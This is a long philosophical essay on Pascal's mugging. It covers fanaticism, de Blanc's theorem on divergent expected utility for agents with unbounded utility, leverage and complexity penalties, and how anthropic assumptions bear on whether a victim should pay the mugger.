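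She can instead say that a 10^-16 chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a sure good, even one as small as curing a single headache. But however finely we divide the range from 10^-16 to 1, it must then contain two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the most trivial benefit at the higher one. Otherwise she could link the steps into a chain of improvements like the devil's and arrive at fanaticism after all. So she must deny that the lower chance of saving 10^(10^10) lives is better than the higher chance of curing a headache, even when the steps are so fine that no one could measure the difference between the two probabilities.

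Opponents of fanaticism who put a limit on utility reject Scale Independence, while those who ignore small probabilities accept the sudden jump. The dilemma is harder to dismiss than the chain of trades because it shows that refusing a trade commits a person to something strange elsewhere. Its weak point is totalism, since anyone who doubts that the value of lives adds up without limit already has a reason to reject Scale Independence. Wilkinson replies that similar arguments work for other theories of value, including one that ranks outcomes by the average value of their lives. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as those of ancient Egypt.

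Many people dismiss fanaticism as absurd, and Wilkinson responds with experiments on how people treat small probabilities. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people round 1% down to zero, their sense that the mugger's offer is worthless is weak evidence that it is. But the experiments do not show that it is also a mistake to round down 10^-16, where rounding matters only if the stakes are astronomical.

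### Uncertainty about fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that a victim who finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive cannot act on the more moderate view. They assume that she has some credence in several theories of value, each of which ranks simple gambles by expected utility, using its own measure of utility. They also assume that her own preferences follow expected utility, and that she prefers gamble A to gamble B if every theory she takes seriously ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher.

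A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If even one of these functions is unbounded, the sum is too, except in unusual cases where another theory's function cancels it out. A small credence in one fanatical theory therefore makes her a fanatic, just as a small credence in the mugger's powers made Pascal pay.

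Because of this resemblance, anyone who already thinks that tiny credences should not have this much influence will take the result as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas allow for that response. A person could instead follow whichever moral theory she finds most credible, an approach that the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend. Her small credence in fanaticism would then have no effect on what she does.

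### Whether a fanatic would hand over the wallet

Few philosophers accept fanaticism. Wilkinson does, and he names Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek as other notable defenders of fanatical choices. He adds that even they mostly accept such choices because expected value theory requires them, not because they see independent support. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cite the paper when they defend strong longtermism, which gives overriding importance to our effects on the far future. They suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance.

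None of this settles whether a fanatic should pay the mugger. Fanaticism concerns a prize that grows while its probability stays fixed, so a fanatic can refuse every offer if her credence falls as fast as the mugger's promises grow. She also has other uses for her money. In Wilkinson's own example, which has no mugger, a donor has $2,000 that would certainly prevent one death from malaria if she gave it to a charity that distributes bednets. She could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. There is a tiny chance that her donation would make infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson holds that funding the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

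A fanatic should therefore compare the mugger's offer with every other long shot. He says his powers are finite, so she should prefer any option with a better chance of an infinite payoff. This may keep her from paying him, but only because she will spend the money on something just as improbable.

The question of an actual mugger came up in an online discussion of the paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*. One participant, apparently Wilkinson himself, accepts Pascal's wager in the moral case but thinks the mugging is probably avoidable. A mugging needs another agent who acts strategically to get what he wants, and someone who maximises expected value might avoid it by adopting a richer rule for dealing with such agents. He calls this speculation and says he has no concrete proposal. Such a rule would not help in the silent versions of the problem, where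 nobody makes an offer.

### A mugger who appeals to the future

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) removes the magic and other universes, which make it easy to suspect that the trouble lies in the mugger's story. Balfour's mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint of beer. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes this beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the only vaccine in time.

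The younger Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the story about the pint a credence of one in a million. The mugger has brought some reading on the future of humanity, which persuades Pascal that the Earth could support about a billion people at a time for another billion years, or some ten quadrillion lives in all:

10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 lives = 10 lives

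Pascal objects that humanity might survive this plague and die out later anyway. He puts the probability of that at 99%, which reduces the expected gain to 0.1 lives. A life has about 20,000 days, so the pint is still worth about 2,000 days of life, and Pascal buys the pint. Balfour's mugger mistakenly gives the figure as 200.

The mugger then tells Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop rather than another might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Every action has some effect on the probability of extinction, and with ten quadrillion lives at stake, tiny differences between those effects will usually outweigh everything else he cares about.

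This version shows that expected utility theory can lead to something very like a mugging without any claim about unseen worlds. It does not require fanaticism, because a person who puts a limit on value would still face it if her limit were well above ten quadrillion lives. But Balfour's mugger is easier to resist than Bostrom's, because facts about the Earth determine the size of the prize and the mugger cannot raise it. If Pascal had thought harder about the chance that a brewery's vaccine depends on one pint, and settled on one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the expected gain before his objection would have been 10^-5 lives, or about five hours.

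### When the sum has no answer

The arguments for paying so far assume that the victim can work out the expected utility of each option. The most serious objection to paying is that she may not be able to, because the mugger's promise is only one of infinitely many hypotheses about what will happen if she hands over her money, and each adds a term to the expected utility of paying.

The St Petersburg game shows what can go wrong. If it pays 2 utils with a probability of 1/2, 4 utils with a probability of 1/4, and so on, its expected utility is:

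(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

A sum converges if its running total settles towards a finite number as one adds terms. This one never does, because the terms do not shrink. The first ten add up to 10 and the first million to a million. One might say the game has infinite expected utility, but that makes it hard to compare with other games whose expected utility is infinite. The Petrograd game, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan invented, always pays one util more than the St Petersburg game. It is therefore clearly better, but its expected utility is also infinite.

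If some of the possible payoffs are bad, the sum may have no value, finite or infinite. The running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … switches between 1 and 0 forever. Pairing each 1 with the −1 after it gives 0, but setting the first 1 aside and pairing the rest gives 1. The victim's hypotheses about muggers, gods and simulations have no natural order, so she has no reason to prefer either answer.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a related difficulty affects every form of fanaticism, including forms that do not use expected utility. Given any prize, fanaticism guarantees a second prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble that combines all these chances is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than every prize it could give. A player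 would therefore swap any prize she won for a fresh copy of the gamble, even though the copy is identical to the gamble she has just played and so cannot be better than it.

A fanatic can avoid this only by rejecting one of two principles that seem hard to doubt. One is that a gamble that turns out at least as well as another in every case is at least as good. The other is that an option better than every possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas call this a serious strike against fanaticism, and the main theories that limit value or discount small probabilities avoid the problem.

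### De Blanc's theorem

A critic might reply that nobody will ever be offered a St Petersburg game. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent with a complexity prior and unbounded utility faces a similar sum whatever it does. He makes four assumptions:

- The environment is an unknown rule that takes a whole number as input and returns a whole number as output. The inputs stand for the agent's actions and the outputs for what it observes. The agent has tried only finitely many inputs.
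- The agent's hypotheses include every computable rule that fits the results so far. A rule is computable if some program can work out its output for every input.
- Each of these hypotheses has a probability above zero, and no lower than a floor that a computer could calculate from the program. A complexity prior meets this condition, because a program's length sets the floor.
- Utility depends only on the output and is unbounded. Its size also stays at or above some computable function that grows without limit.

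Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input does not converge. Expected utility always converges when the utility function is bounded, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof finds infinitely many hypotheses whose payoffs are large enough to outweigh their low probabilities:

1. Number all the programs and choose an untried input. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program up to number x gives for that input. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often. To see why, suppose that some computable function F stayed above B for ever. Someone could then write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) would have to be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
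2. Turn each program into a hypothesis that fits the evidence. The hypothesis repeats the known results for inputs the agent has tried. For any other input, it returns an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the number the original program produced. A computer can carry out this conversion, so it can also calculate the floor on each new hypothesis's probability.
3. Since B overtakes every computable function infinitely often, it overtakes 1 divided by that floor infinitely often. In each such case, the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability, so multiplying the two gives a term of size 1 or more. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot settle.

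As programs get longer, their probability falls at a rate a computer can calculate, but the largest number they can produce grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 is an early, relatively small example of this growth. A steeper penalty for length would not help, as long as a computer could still calculate a lower bound on the probability from the program.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its entire infinite sequence of perceptions. The model covers theoretical systems such as AIXI, an idealised AI agent that chooses actions by comparing expected utilities. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.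 "Pay the mugger" and "never pay the mugger" are both policies, so the theory cannot rank one above the other.

An agent can lack a best policy even when the value of each policy is clear. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that ought to take an action at some point but would always do better to wait one more step. The paper guarantees a best policy by requiring utility to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough along a history can make only a slight difference to its value. When there are finitely many possibilities at each step, a standard result in topology implies that any continuous utility function over endless histories is bounded. An agent with such a utility function has a best policy, but the mugger's argument needs an agent whose utility has no upper limit.

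### Payoffs that nobody observes

De Blanc's theorem fits Bostrom's main offer, in which Pascal would notice the happy days, better than it fits Yudkowsky's threat to people the victim never perceives. In de Blanc's 2007 model, a hypothesis is a rule that connects inputs to outputs. A world with a googolplex of hidden people and a world without them count as the same hypothesis if they give the agent the same outputs, so the model cannot represent a payoff that the agent can never verify.

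De Blanc says that the most questionable assumption in his 2009 paper may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to supposing that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends but not about the people themselves. If utility depends on anything other than perceptions, his result does not apply, and whether expected utility exists depends on the utility function. He adds that someone might be able to extend the argument.

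De Blanc's proof could perhaps be extended to payoffs that the agent cannot see. In this extension, each hypothesis describes a whole world, including its unseen parts, and utility is the number of people saved there. For each program that outputs a number, there is a world that looks exactly like ours but in which paying the mugger saves that many people out of sight. Describing this world takes only slightly more information than describing ours and the program. If the prior gives each such world a probability above a computable lower bound, de Blanc's reasoning again produces infinitely many terms of size 1 or more. This sketch relies on added assumptions, but it suggests that the expected utility sum still fails to converge when the payoff is hidden.

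Hiding the payoff also removes a remedy. In the 2007 model, an agent that tries an input learns its output, so the input's expected utility becomes a single known number. The victim of an other-world mugging never learns the output, so her expected utility remains an endless sum.

### Replies open to a defender of paying

A defender can point out that fanaticism itself does not depend on these sums. It compares a sure good with a gamble with one finite prize, and both have a finite expected utility. Wilkinson's arguments for it do not use expected utility at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks de Blanc's theorem refutes fanaticism, but it gives less support to the case for paying, because the victim's real options are not gambles with one prize. She could show that paying is better if the mugger's promise were the only remote possibility, but not once she includes all the others.

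Perhaps she needs a better kind of number, such as the surreal numbers, which Chen and Rubio (2020) use in *Surreal Decisions*. This system, discovered by the mathematician John Conway, contains all the ordinary numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones, and they all obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Consider three coin bets that pay an infinite prize on heads. On tails, one pays 10,000 utils, another pays nothing, and the third loses 10,000. With the ordinary symbol for infinity, all three have the same expected utility. If the infinite prize is the surreal number ω, their expected utilities are ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000, which puts them in the right order. Subtracting ω from ω also gives a definite answer, 0.

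This is progress on Pascal's wager, because tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God now has half the value of wagering outright. But it does not solve Pascal's mugging. Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to cases with finitely many possible states of the world and leave cases with infinitely many to future work. The mugging is difficult because it involves an endless list of finite payoffs, not a single infinite one. To add them up, a surreal theory would need a rule for infinite sums, which it does not yet have.

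Another approach, Colyvan's relative expectation theory, compares options case by case instead of giving each one a total. The Petrograd game pays one util more than the St Petersburg game however the coins fall, so the difference between them is exactly 1, even though neither has a finite total. The theory can also remove anything that will happen whether or not the victim pays, such as a vast population in a distant universe that she cannot affect. But the mugger's payoff depends on whether she pays, and so do the payoffs in all the rival hypotheses that resemble his. The differences between paying and refusing therefore include terms that do not shrink, and their sum has the same problem as before.

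De Blanc lists other assumptions that one could change. He thinks the simplest change is to make utility bounded, but that gives up fanaticism. One could also use a utility function that no computer can calculate. His example sets the value of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. This function is unbounded, yet every policy has a finite expected utility, because a short program cannot produce a complex sequence. A defender of paying could hardly accept this function, though, because a promise of 3^^^^3 happy days is valuable for the number of days, and that number has a very short description.

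The victim could also count only the finitely many hypotheses she has thought about. Every sum then converges, and paying may well have the highest expected value, because the mugger has just made her think about his offer. This is the most direct way to save the case for paying, and it may be close to how people really make decisions. But her answer then depends on which stories she happens to have heard. If another stranger promises her twice as much for not paying, she should change her mind.

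She might instead keep all the hypotheses and change their probabilities. De Blanc's proof relies on a lower bound for each probability that a computer can calculate from the program alone, and a prior that falls with the size of the payoff may not have one. If the probability of each payoff falls fast enough as the payoff grows, the sums converge even with unbounded utility. The theory then gives her an answer again, but that answer may be to keep her money.

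## Making the probability fall as the stakes rise

Bostrom's Pascal states his credence before he hears the size of the promise. Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply in the same issue of *Analysis*, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In an equivalent version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1, which happens exactly when m is greater than n. Pascal's credence is 1/10^16, so he has in effect gone first with 10^16, and he loses to 10^18. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal makes the same complaint about going first.

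Pascal should therefore wait for the promise and then choose a credence that suits its size. According to the online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann thinks it "extremely implausible" that the credence should be independent of the promise. Baumann adds that Bostrom's Pascal already adjusted his credence when the promise was of money, rating a return of 20,000 livres much less likely than one of 100, and that the mugger did not object. Baumann also suggests that Pascal could get rid of the mugger by asking him to come back tomorrow, when Pascal will have won the lottery, or by making him a counter-offer he cannot refuse, on condition that he nails a schnitzel to his left knee.

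A LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging and the order of quantification*, puts the disagreement into logical notation. The mugger claims that for every credence P there is a payoff X so large that P × X exceeds the price. This is true if Pascal fixes P in advance. But if P depends on X, Pascal can hold instead that for every X, P(X) × X is too small to be worth any sum he could hand over. This position is logically consistent, but he still needs a reason to think it is true.

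### How fast the credence must fall

If the victim's credence in a promise of N lives falls more slowly than N rises, the mugger can still win by raising N. If her credence is c/N for some fixed number c, every promise has an expected payoff of c lives. If it falls faster, say as 1/N^2, larger promises are worth less to her than smaller ones.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* sets out these three cases and recommends c/N. In its argument, a mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of asking once for $20, and promises a correspondingly smaller reward each time. A victim whose credence falls faster than the promise rises might pay all the pennies but refuse the $20, although the total price and total reward are the same. The essay claims that a credence of c/N avoids this inconsistency, but it does not. If c is worth five cents to her, each penny buys five cents' worth of expected good, and so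 does the $20, so she will pay the pennies and refuse the $20. She would value the two deals equally only if her credence were fixed, and the mugger can exploit a fixed credence. Her choice may not be a mistake, since 2,000 modest promises are easier to believe than a single enormous one.

She also has to decide how large c should be. A reader commenting on another LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, proposes that probability times utility must never exceed some limit. Another reader replies that if the limit is worth 20 happy years of life, muggers can take nearly everything she owns, and if it is much lower, she will not bother to save for retirement.

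The post itself objects that the credence may stop falling altogether. Bostrom's mugger would use the same magic to deliver ten extra days or a quintillion, so Pascal's doubt is mostly about whether the magic exists. Suppose Pascal gives some small credence to the mugger being able to deliver any finite number of days and keeping his promises. Then his credence in a promise of N days can never fall below that level, however large N is.

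One reader defended Baumann with an example in which Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver on any promise at 10^-30, and the mugger then promises an easy card trick. Pascal's credence should jump to about 0.8, so his original figure was only an average over very different promises, and he must revise it when he hears the specific promise. The post's author answered that the mugger would do the trick by ordinary means, and that the chance of his doing it by magic is as low as ever. This answer is right, and it suggests that the credence starts high for things an ordinary man can do, drops steeply as the promises go beyond his means, and levels off once only magic could fulfil them. Baumann's point about the livres applies to the steep drop, but the mugger's offer is in the range where the credence has already levelled off.

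*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* tries to rule out such a floor by arguing that infinitely many promises, each with a positive probability, would have a total probability of 1 or infinity, which is absurd. But infinitely many positive probabilities can total less than 1, as 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on adds up to 1/2. The probabilities here don't have to add up to 1 or less either, because "he would deliver 10^18 days if he promised them" and "he would deliver 10^20 days if he promised them" can both be true.

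The probabilities of rival hypotheses about how many people will be saved must eventually fall as the number rises. Exactly N people will be saved for one value of N, so the probabilities of all the values together cannot exceed 1. Most large values must therefore have a probability below 1/N, but the mugger can choose an exception. If every power of ten (10, 100, 1,000 and so on) has a probability of 1/N, these probabilities add up to only 1/9. Numbers as far apart as 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 can have probabilities much higher than 1/N without pushing the total above 1. The laws of probability alone therefore don't protect the victim, and she needs some fact about her situation that makes it unlikely she can affect so many people.

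### Few people can hold the fate of many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a fact in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed that we should expect little connection between worlds in which huge numbers of people suffer and what any random person claims they can bring about. A country of 50 million people has one president, so someone who knows only that she lives there should give herself a 1 in 50 million chance of being president. Likewise, if N people exist and one of them can decide the fate of all the others, someone who knows only that she is one of the N should give herself a 1/N chance of being that person. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

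He allows for shared responsibility by setting two generous limits. At most ten people's decisions can be jointly responsible for an event, and at most ten such events can settle what becomes of any one person. So no more than 100 people can hold a given person's fate. If we draw a line from each person to everybody who holds her fate, a population of T has at most 100 × T lines. Someone who holds the fate of N people is at the end of N lines, so there can be at most 100 × T/N such people. Dividing by T, the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N. This limit does not depend on T, so the victim does not need to know how many people exist.

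The count assumes a finite population. In an infinite row of people, the first could control the fate of the first N people, the second the fate of the next N, and so on. Everyone would then control the fate of N people, and no one's fate would be controlled by more than one person. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rationality should not depend on whether cosmologists currently think the universe is infinite. Yudkowsky replies that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity may be at fault.

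For a finite population, the penalty cancels the increase in the stakes. A prior of about 1/N multiplied by N lives gives an expected value of about one life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The penalty also has a justification independent of the mugging, unlike a rule that the victim adopts to keep her money.

### What a lifetime of evidence can show

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a woman stays unconvinced even after the sky tears open because she applies a leverage penalty, which sets her prior for being able to save a googolplex people at one in a googolplex. She explains that ordinary evidence can overcome a prior of 2^-100, but overcoming one in a googolplex would take about a googol bits. The mugger offers to rearrange the planets and let the observatories confirm it, but this would not help, because the chance that her neurons have spontaneously rearranged themselves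 to fake the experience is greater than one in a googolplex.

Yudkowsky limits the evidence a person could receive. He assumes that her senses deliver a megabit per second for a century, or about 3 × 10^15 bits, and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. No bit can therefore favour a hypothesis by more than about a trillion to one. A century of evidence could favour it by about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, and Yudkowsky allows a much higher limit of 10^(10^26) to 1. Both figures are negligible next to a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100).

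A few days later, the woman is at work in a physics institute when a colleague shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex lives. People alive today could prevent those lives by destroying civilisation, so if the equations are true, people today have a degree of influence that she considers almost impossible. She tells her colleague that the equations must be wrong. The penalty makes her reject good physics because of what it implies about her own importance, which is harder to defend than disbelieving a stranger in an alley.

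Yudkowsky later noticed that a victim who updates on the evidence can act sensibly even if she never believes the mugger. Suppose she thought there was less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the sky would open, and that it would certainly open if the mugger were telling the truth. When it opens, the probability of his story rises at least a billionfold, from 1/N to 10^9/N:

10^9 × 1/N × N lives = 10^9 lives

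She still thinks he is almost certainly lying, but she pays because five dollars is a small price for a billion expected lives. The result would have been the same if he had promised 3^^^4 lives instead of 3^^^3, because the value of his offer now depends only on the strength of his evidence.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives a more general form of this result. Evidence that had a probability of q beforehand can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/q. It can therefore multiply an expected payoff by at most 1/q too (leaving harms aside), so a victim whose expected payoff starts finite can never observe anything that makes it infinite. A comment under *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* gives an example. Someone whose prior for the nth outcome is proportional to 1/3^n can never come to believe that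 every outcome has a probability of 1/2^n, as in the St Petersburg game. The evidence would have to multiply the nth probability by an amount proportional to 1.5^n, which grows without limit.

### Yudkowsky's unease

Yudkowsky calls this line of reasoning "a bit suspicious" and too clever. He is uncomfortable with a victim who hands over five dollars while giving odds of 10^9/3^^^3 that it will do any good. If he saw the sky torn open, he says, he would start to doubt the prior itself. A person with well-calibrated probabilities almost never sees strong evidence for something she had rated at 10^-100. If she does, she has most likely misjudged either the prior or the evidence, and she should reconsider both rather than mechanically apply Bayes's theorem, which would only raise her credence to about 10^-90.

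The mugger in his dialogue tries to exploit this. Yudkowsky has just admitted that he would take the story seriously if the sky opened. The mugger argues that since no evidence can favour a hypothesis by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, Yudkowsky's present credence must be at least about one in 10^(10^26), and 3^^^3 lives easily outweigh those odds. Yudkowsky refuses to pay and concedes that he is being incoherent. He compares himself to a mathematician who gives a theorem a probability of 50% because she has not yet seen that it follows from her axioms. After someone shows her a lemma that makes the connection obvious, she gives the lemma and the theorem together a probability of 90%. Her earlier and later probabilities are inconsistent, because two claims can't be more probable together than one of them alone, but she has made no mistake that a person with limited time to think could have avoided.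 Similarly, Yudkowsky might discover that he had miscalculated his prior if he saw the sky open, but he can't discover this by imagining it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the mathematician does not know beforehand what the lemma will show her, whereas Yudkowsky already knows how he would react if the sky opened. Suppose he thinks the sky has a 10^-20 probability of opening, and would give the mugger's story a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it did. If he trusts that reaction, he should already give the story a probability of at least 10^-23, and the leverage penalty no longer protects him. If he does not trust it, he should not plan to react that way.

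### Adding a penalty for complexity

Even if the mugger offers no dramatic evidence, a leverage penalty can still leave the victim willing to pay. If her credence is exactly 1/N, an offer of N lives for five dollars is worth one expected life, which the mugger can fairly call a bargain. In Yudkowsky's version, she then haggles. She offers a penny for N/500 lives, and since her credence in the smaller promise is 500/N, the penny also buys one expected life, so she pays it. The penalty was meant to protect her from muggers, but under it, paying them saves more expected lives per dollar than giving to any charity.

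Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity prior. If describing the mugger's story takes K bits, its prior is 2^-K × 1/N, and the expected payoff before any evidence is:

2^-K × 1/N × N lives = 2^-K lives

With K at 332 bits, the expected gain is about 10^-100 lives, which is not worth a penny. Combining the two penalties also makes the sum over all hypotheses converge. With the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one life to the sum, a 1/(N+1) chance of saving N+1 lives adds another, and the sum grows without limit. With both penalties, each hypothesis adds 2^-K lives, and these weights add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because no computer can calculate from a program alone how large a number the program will print, and so how small 1/N will be.

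But with the complexity penalty, the billion-to-one evidence she gets when the sky opens raises the expected payoff only from 10^-100 to 10^-91 lives, so the victim should still refuse. Raising it to one life would take evidence of 10^100 to 1. That is far below Yudkowsky's ceiling for a century of experience, but a single spectacular scene may not supply it. If there is even a 10^-20 chance that she would hallucinate the same scene, the evidence favours the mugger by at most 10^20 to 1. So the combined rule gives a sensible result in the quiet alley, but it may make the victim a Muggle again once the sky opens. At that point Yudkowsky would rethink the prior, though he admits that he has not specified exactly how.

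He asks whether any reality could match the two penalties. His best candidate is the largest of the physicist Max Tegmark's proposed multiverses, in which every mathematical structure exists. Each universe would get a share of "magical reality fluid" that halves with each extra bit in the universe's description, and would divide that share equally among everything in it that can be a cause or an effect. He chose the silly name to mark something he doesn't understand. He offers the multiverse mainly as evidence that the two penalties are consistent with each other, and does not claim that it exists. He presented the combined prior as his best idea for an AI that has to reason about explosively large worlds, but he called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

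Some readers thought he was patching a broken theory. One told him that if the best theories of belief and choice together give an absurd result, at least one is wrong and needs replacing. Others objected that probabilities should describe the world, so it is a mistake to adjust them just because some utilities have grown too large. This is a good objection to a penalty whose only purpose is to make the sums converge. It has less force against Hanson's count, which is a reason to think vast influence really is rare.

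A neater approach gets both penalties from one rule. To describe her whole situation, the victim has to specify her world and then her own place in it. Picking one person out of N generally takes about log2(N) bits, which multiplies the probability by 2^-log2(N), or 1/N, so the leverage penalty is a complexity penalty on her location. However, some locations have short descriptions. "The person to whom the operator of this machine spoke" might pick her out in a few hundred bits, however many people the machine contains. If such descriptions count, the penalty stops growing after a few hundred bits, and her credence has a floor again.

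### A prior of 10^-68

Ordinary evidence can overcome the leverage penalty when the stakes are limited to the galaxies we can reach. Yudkowsky supposes that those galaxies could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived on Earth. By his count, the prior probability of being one of those people is about 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around an ordinary room provides enough evidence, because only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries would contain experiences like that.

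*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a similar case as an objection. A cure for global warming would affect everyone who lives in the coming centuries, so a leverage penalty implies that our prior probability of achieving one should be as low as one in trillions. But about 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome a prior of one in a trillion, and our knowledge of the climate and our place in history could easily provide that much.

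In a population as large as the mugger's googolplex, some people will hallucinate this exact alley and offer by chance, and they will vastly outnumber the one person to whom it really happens. In a population of 10^80, such hallucinations are too rare to matter, but deliberate copies might matter. If later civilisations run 10^20 simulations of their ancestors for every real life on Earth, a person who seems to be living on Earth probably has much less influence than she thinks. Yudkowsky says that this reduces her leverage, though what is left may still be large, and that the penalty itself gives her no reason to believe in the simulations.

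Yudkowsky also warns of a subtler way to become a Muggle. Someone starts with a prior of one in a million that she will do something important. She then dismisses every sign that she might, because deluded people see such signs too. No evidence can change her mind, even though her prior was not extreme. He points out that by the same reasoning she should doubt that she lives on Earth, since people with as much influence as those on Earth are so rare.

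### Paperclips, dust specks and days

Hanson's count works because the victim is a person and people are at stake. But a mugger could also promise 3^^^^3 paperclips to an agent that cares only about paperclips. The agent could not have turned out to be a paperclip, so it is unclear why the number of paperclips should affect its chance of being in a position to create them. Yudkowsky's more general version counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people, whether or not those points have minds. This covers paperclips only if the agent treats its own position as a random draw from a pool made up almost entirely of things that cannot think.

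One of Yudkowsky's readers found a case that escapes the penalty even when the stakes are people. In it, the operator of our simulation runs many human histories, one after another. In each one, he tells a few carefully chosen people that for five dollars he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex histories. Perhaps one person in a billion receives such an offer, and that proportion stays the same however many histories he runs. The case escapes Hanson's count because, if everyone refuses, any one of a huge number of earlier people could have prevented the same speck. That number isn't limited to ten or 100. A speck of dust also doesn't settle anyone's fate, but someone who adds up harms will still count a googolplex of them.

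Bostrom's main offer raises another difficulty, because every benefit goes to Pascal. He would hold the fate of only one person, himself, and a count of people gives N = 1 and no penalty at all. To get one, he has to count days. If the mugger is honest, Pascal's life will contain about 10^18 days, and on only one of them does he decide whether to have the rest. The chance that a randomly chosen day of that life is the decisive one is about 10^-18. If he applies this on top of his original credence of 10^-16, the expected gain is:

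10^-16 × 10^-18 × 10^18 utils = 10^-16 utils

The wallet is worth 1 util, so he should keep it. Yudkowsky already measures the future in centuries of life, so counting days fits his approach. But Pascal must reason as though today might have been any day of his life, including one a trillion years from now, even though he knows he is standing in a street in the seventeenth century. The penalty applies only if he treats this as surprising if the mugger is telling the truth, because so few of the 10^18 days would look like today. It would be much less surprising if he had an ordinary life of perhaps 25,000 days.

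### Who else is having this experience

Bystanders who overhear the mugger also seem to be a problem for the penalty. A bystander controls nobody's fate, so perhaps the penalty allows her to believe that the victim could save 3^^^3 people. But she has seen and heard the same things as the victim, so it would be odd if they disagreed. It would be even odder if offering to pay the five dollars herself made her lose that belief.

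A lottery example resolves the puzzle. Suppose one person on a planet of a trillion wins a prize, and an official visits her house to collect her identity card. The same day, pranksters dressed as officials visit one person in a million, so there are a million false officials and one real one. Anyone who opens the door to an official should think it a million to one that he is a prankster, and so should a neighbour who sees him arrive, because the ratio of false to real visits is the same for both. The mugger's victim and the passer-by are likewise both near an event that, if real, happens to almost no one, so they should apply the same penalty.

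The victim's credence therefore depends on how she compares worlds of different sizes, and philosophers disagree on how to do that. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly selected from all the people who exist. Under the self-indication assumption, which Hanson accepts, she should also favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people who would be in her situation if it were true.

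Suppose there are two possible worlds. The small one has 10^10 people, and one in a billion of them meets a lying mugger. The big one has 10^20 people, one of whom meets an honest mugger and can save all the rest. Before considering her own place in either world, the victim thinks the big world is a million times less likely than the small one. The results depend on whether one in a billion people in the big world also meets a lying mugger.

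| Assumption | Lying muggers in the big world? | Credence that her mugger is honest | Expected lives saved by paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Yes | about 10^-17 | about 1,000 |
| Self-sampling | No | about 10^-17 | about 1,000 |
| Self-indication | Yes | about 10^-11 | about 10^9 |
| Self-indication | No | about 10^-7 | about 10^13 |

If the big world had 10^21 people instead of 10^20, the first three figures for expected lives would stay about the same, because the credence would fall tenfold. The fourth would rise to 10^14. In the fourth case, each world contains a fixed number of people in the victim's situation, ten in the small one and one in the big one, so self-indication gives her no reason to lower her credence as the population grows. Without that penalty, the mugger can again raise his offer as far as he likes. He only needs to say that the people he would save never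 think they have met a mugger like him. If he says instead that they are copies of the victim, all having her present experience, self-indication multiplies the probability of his story by their number.

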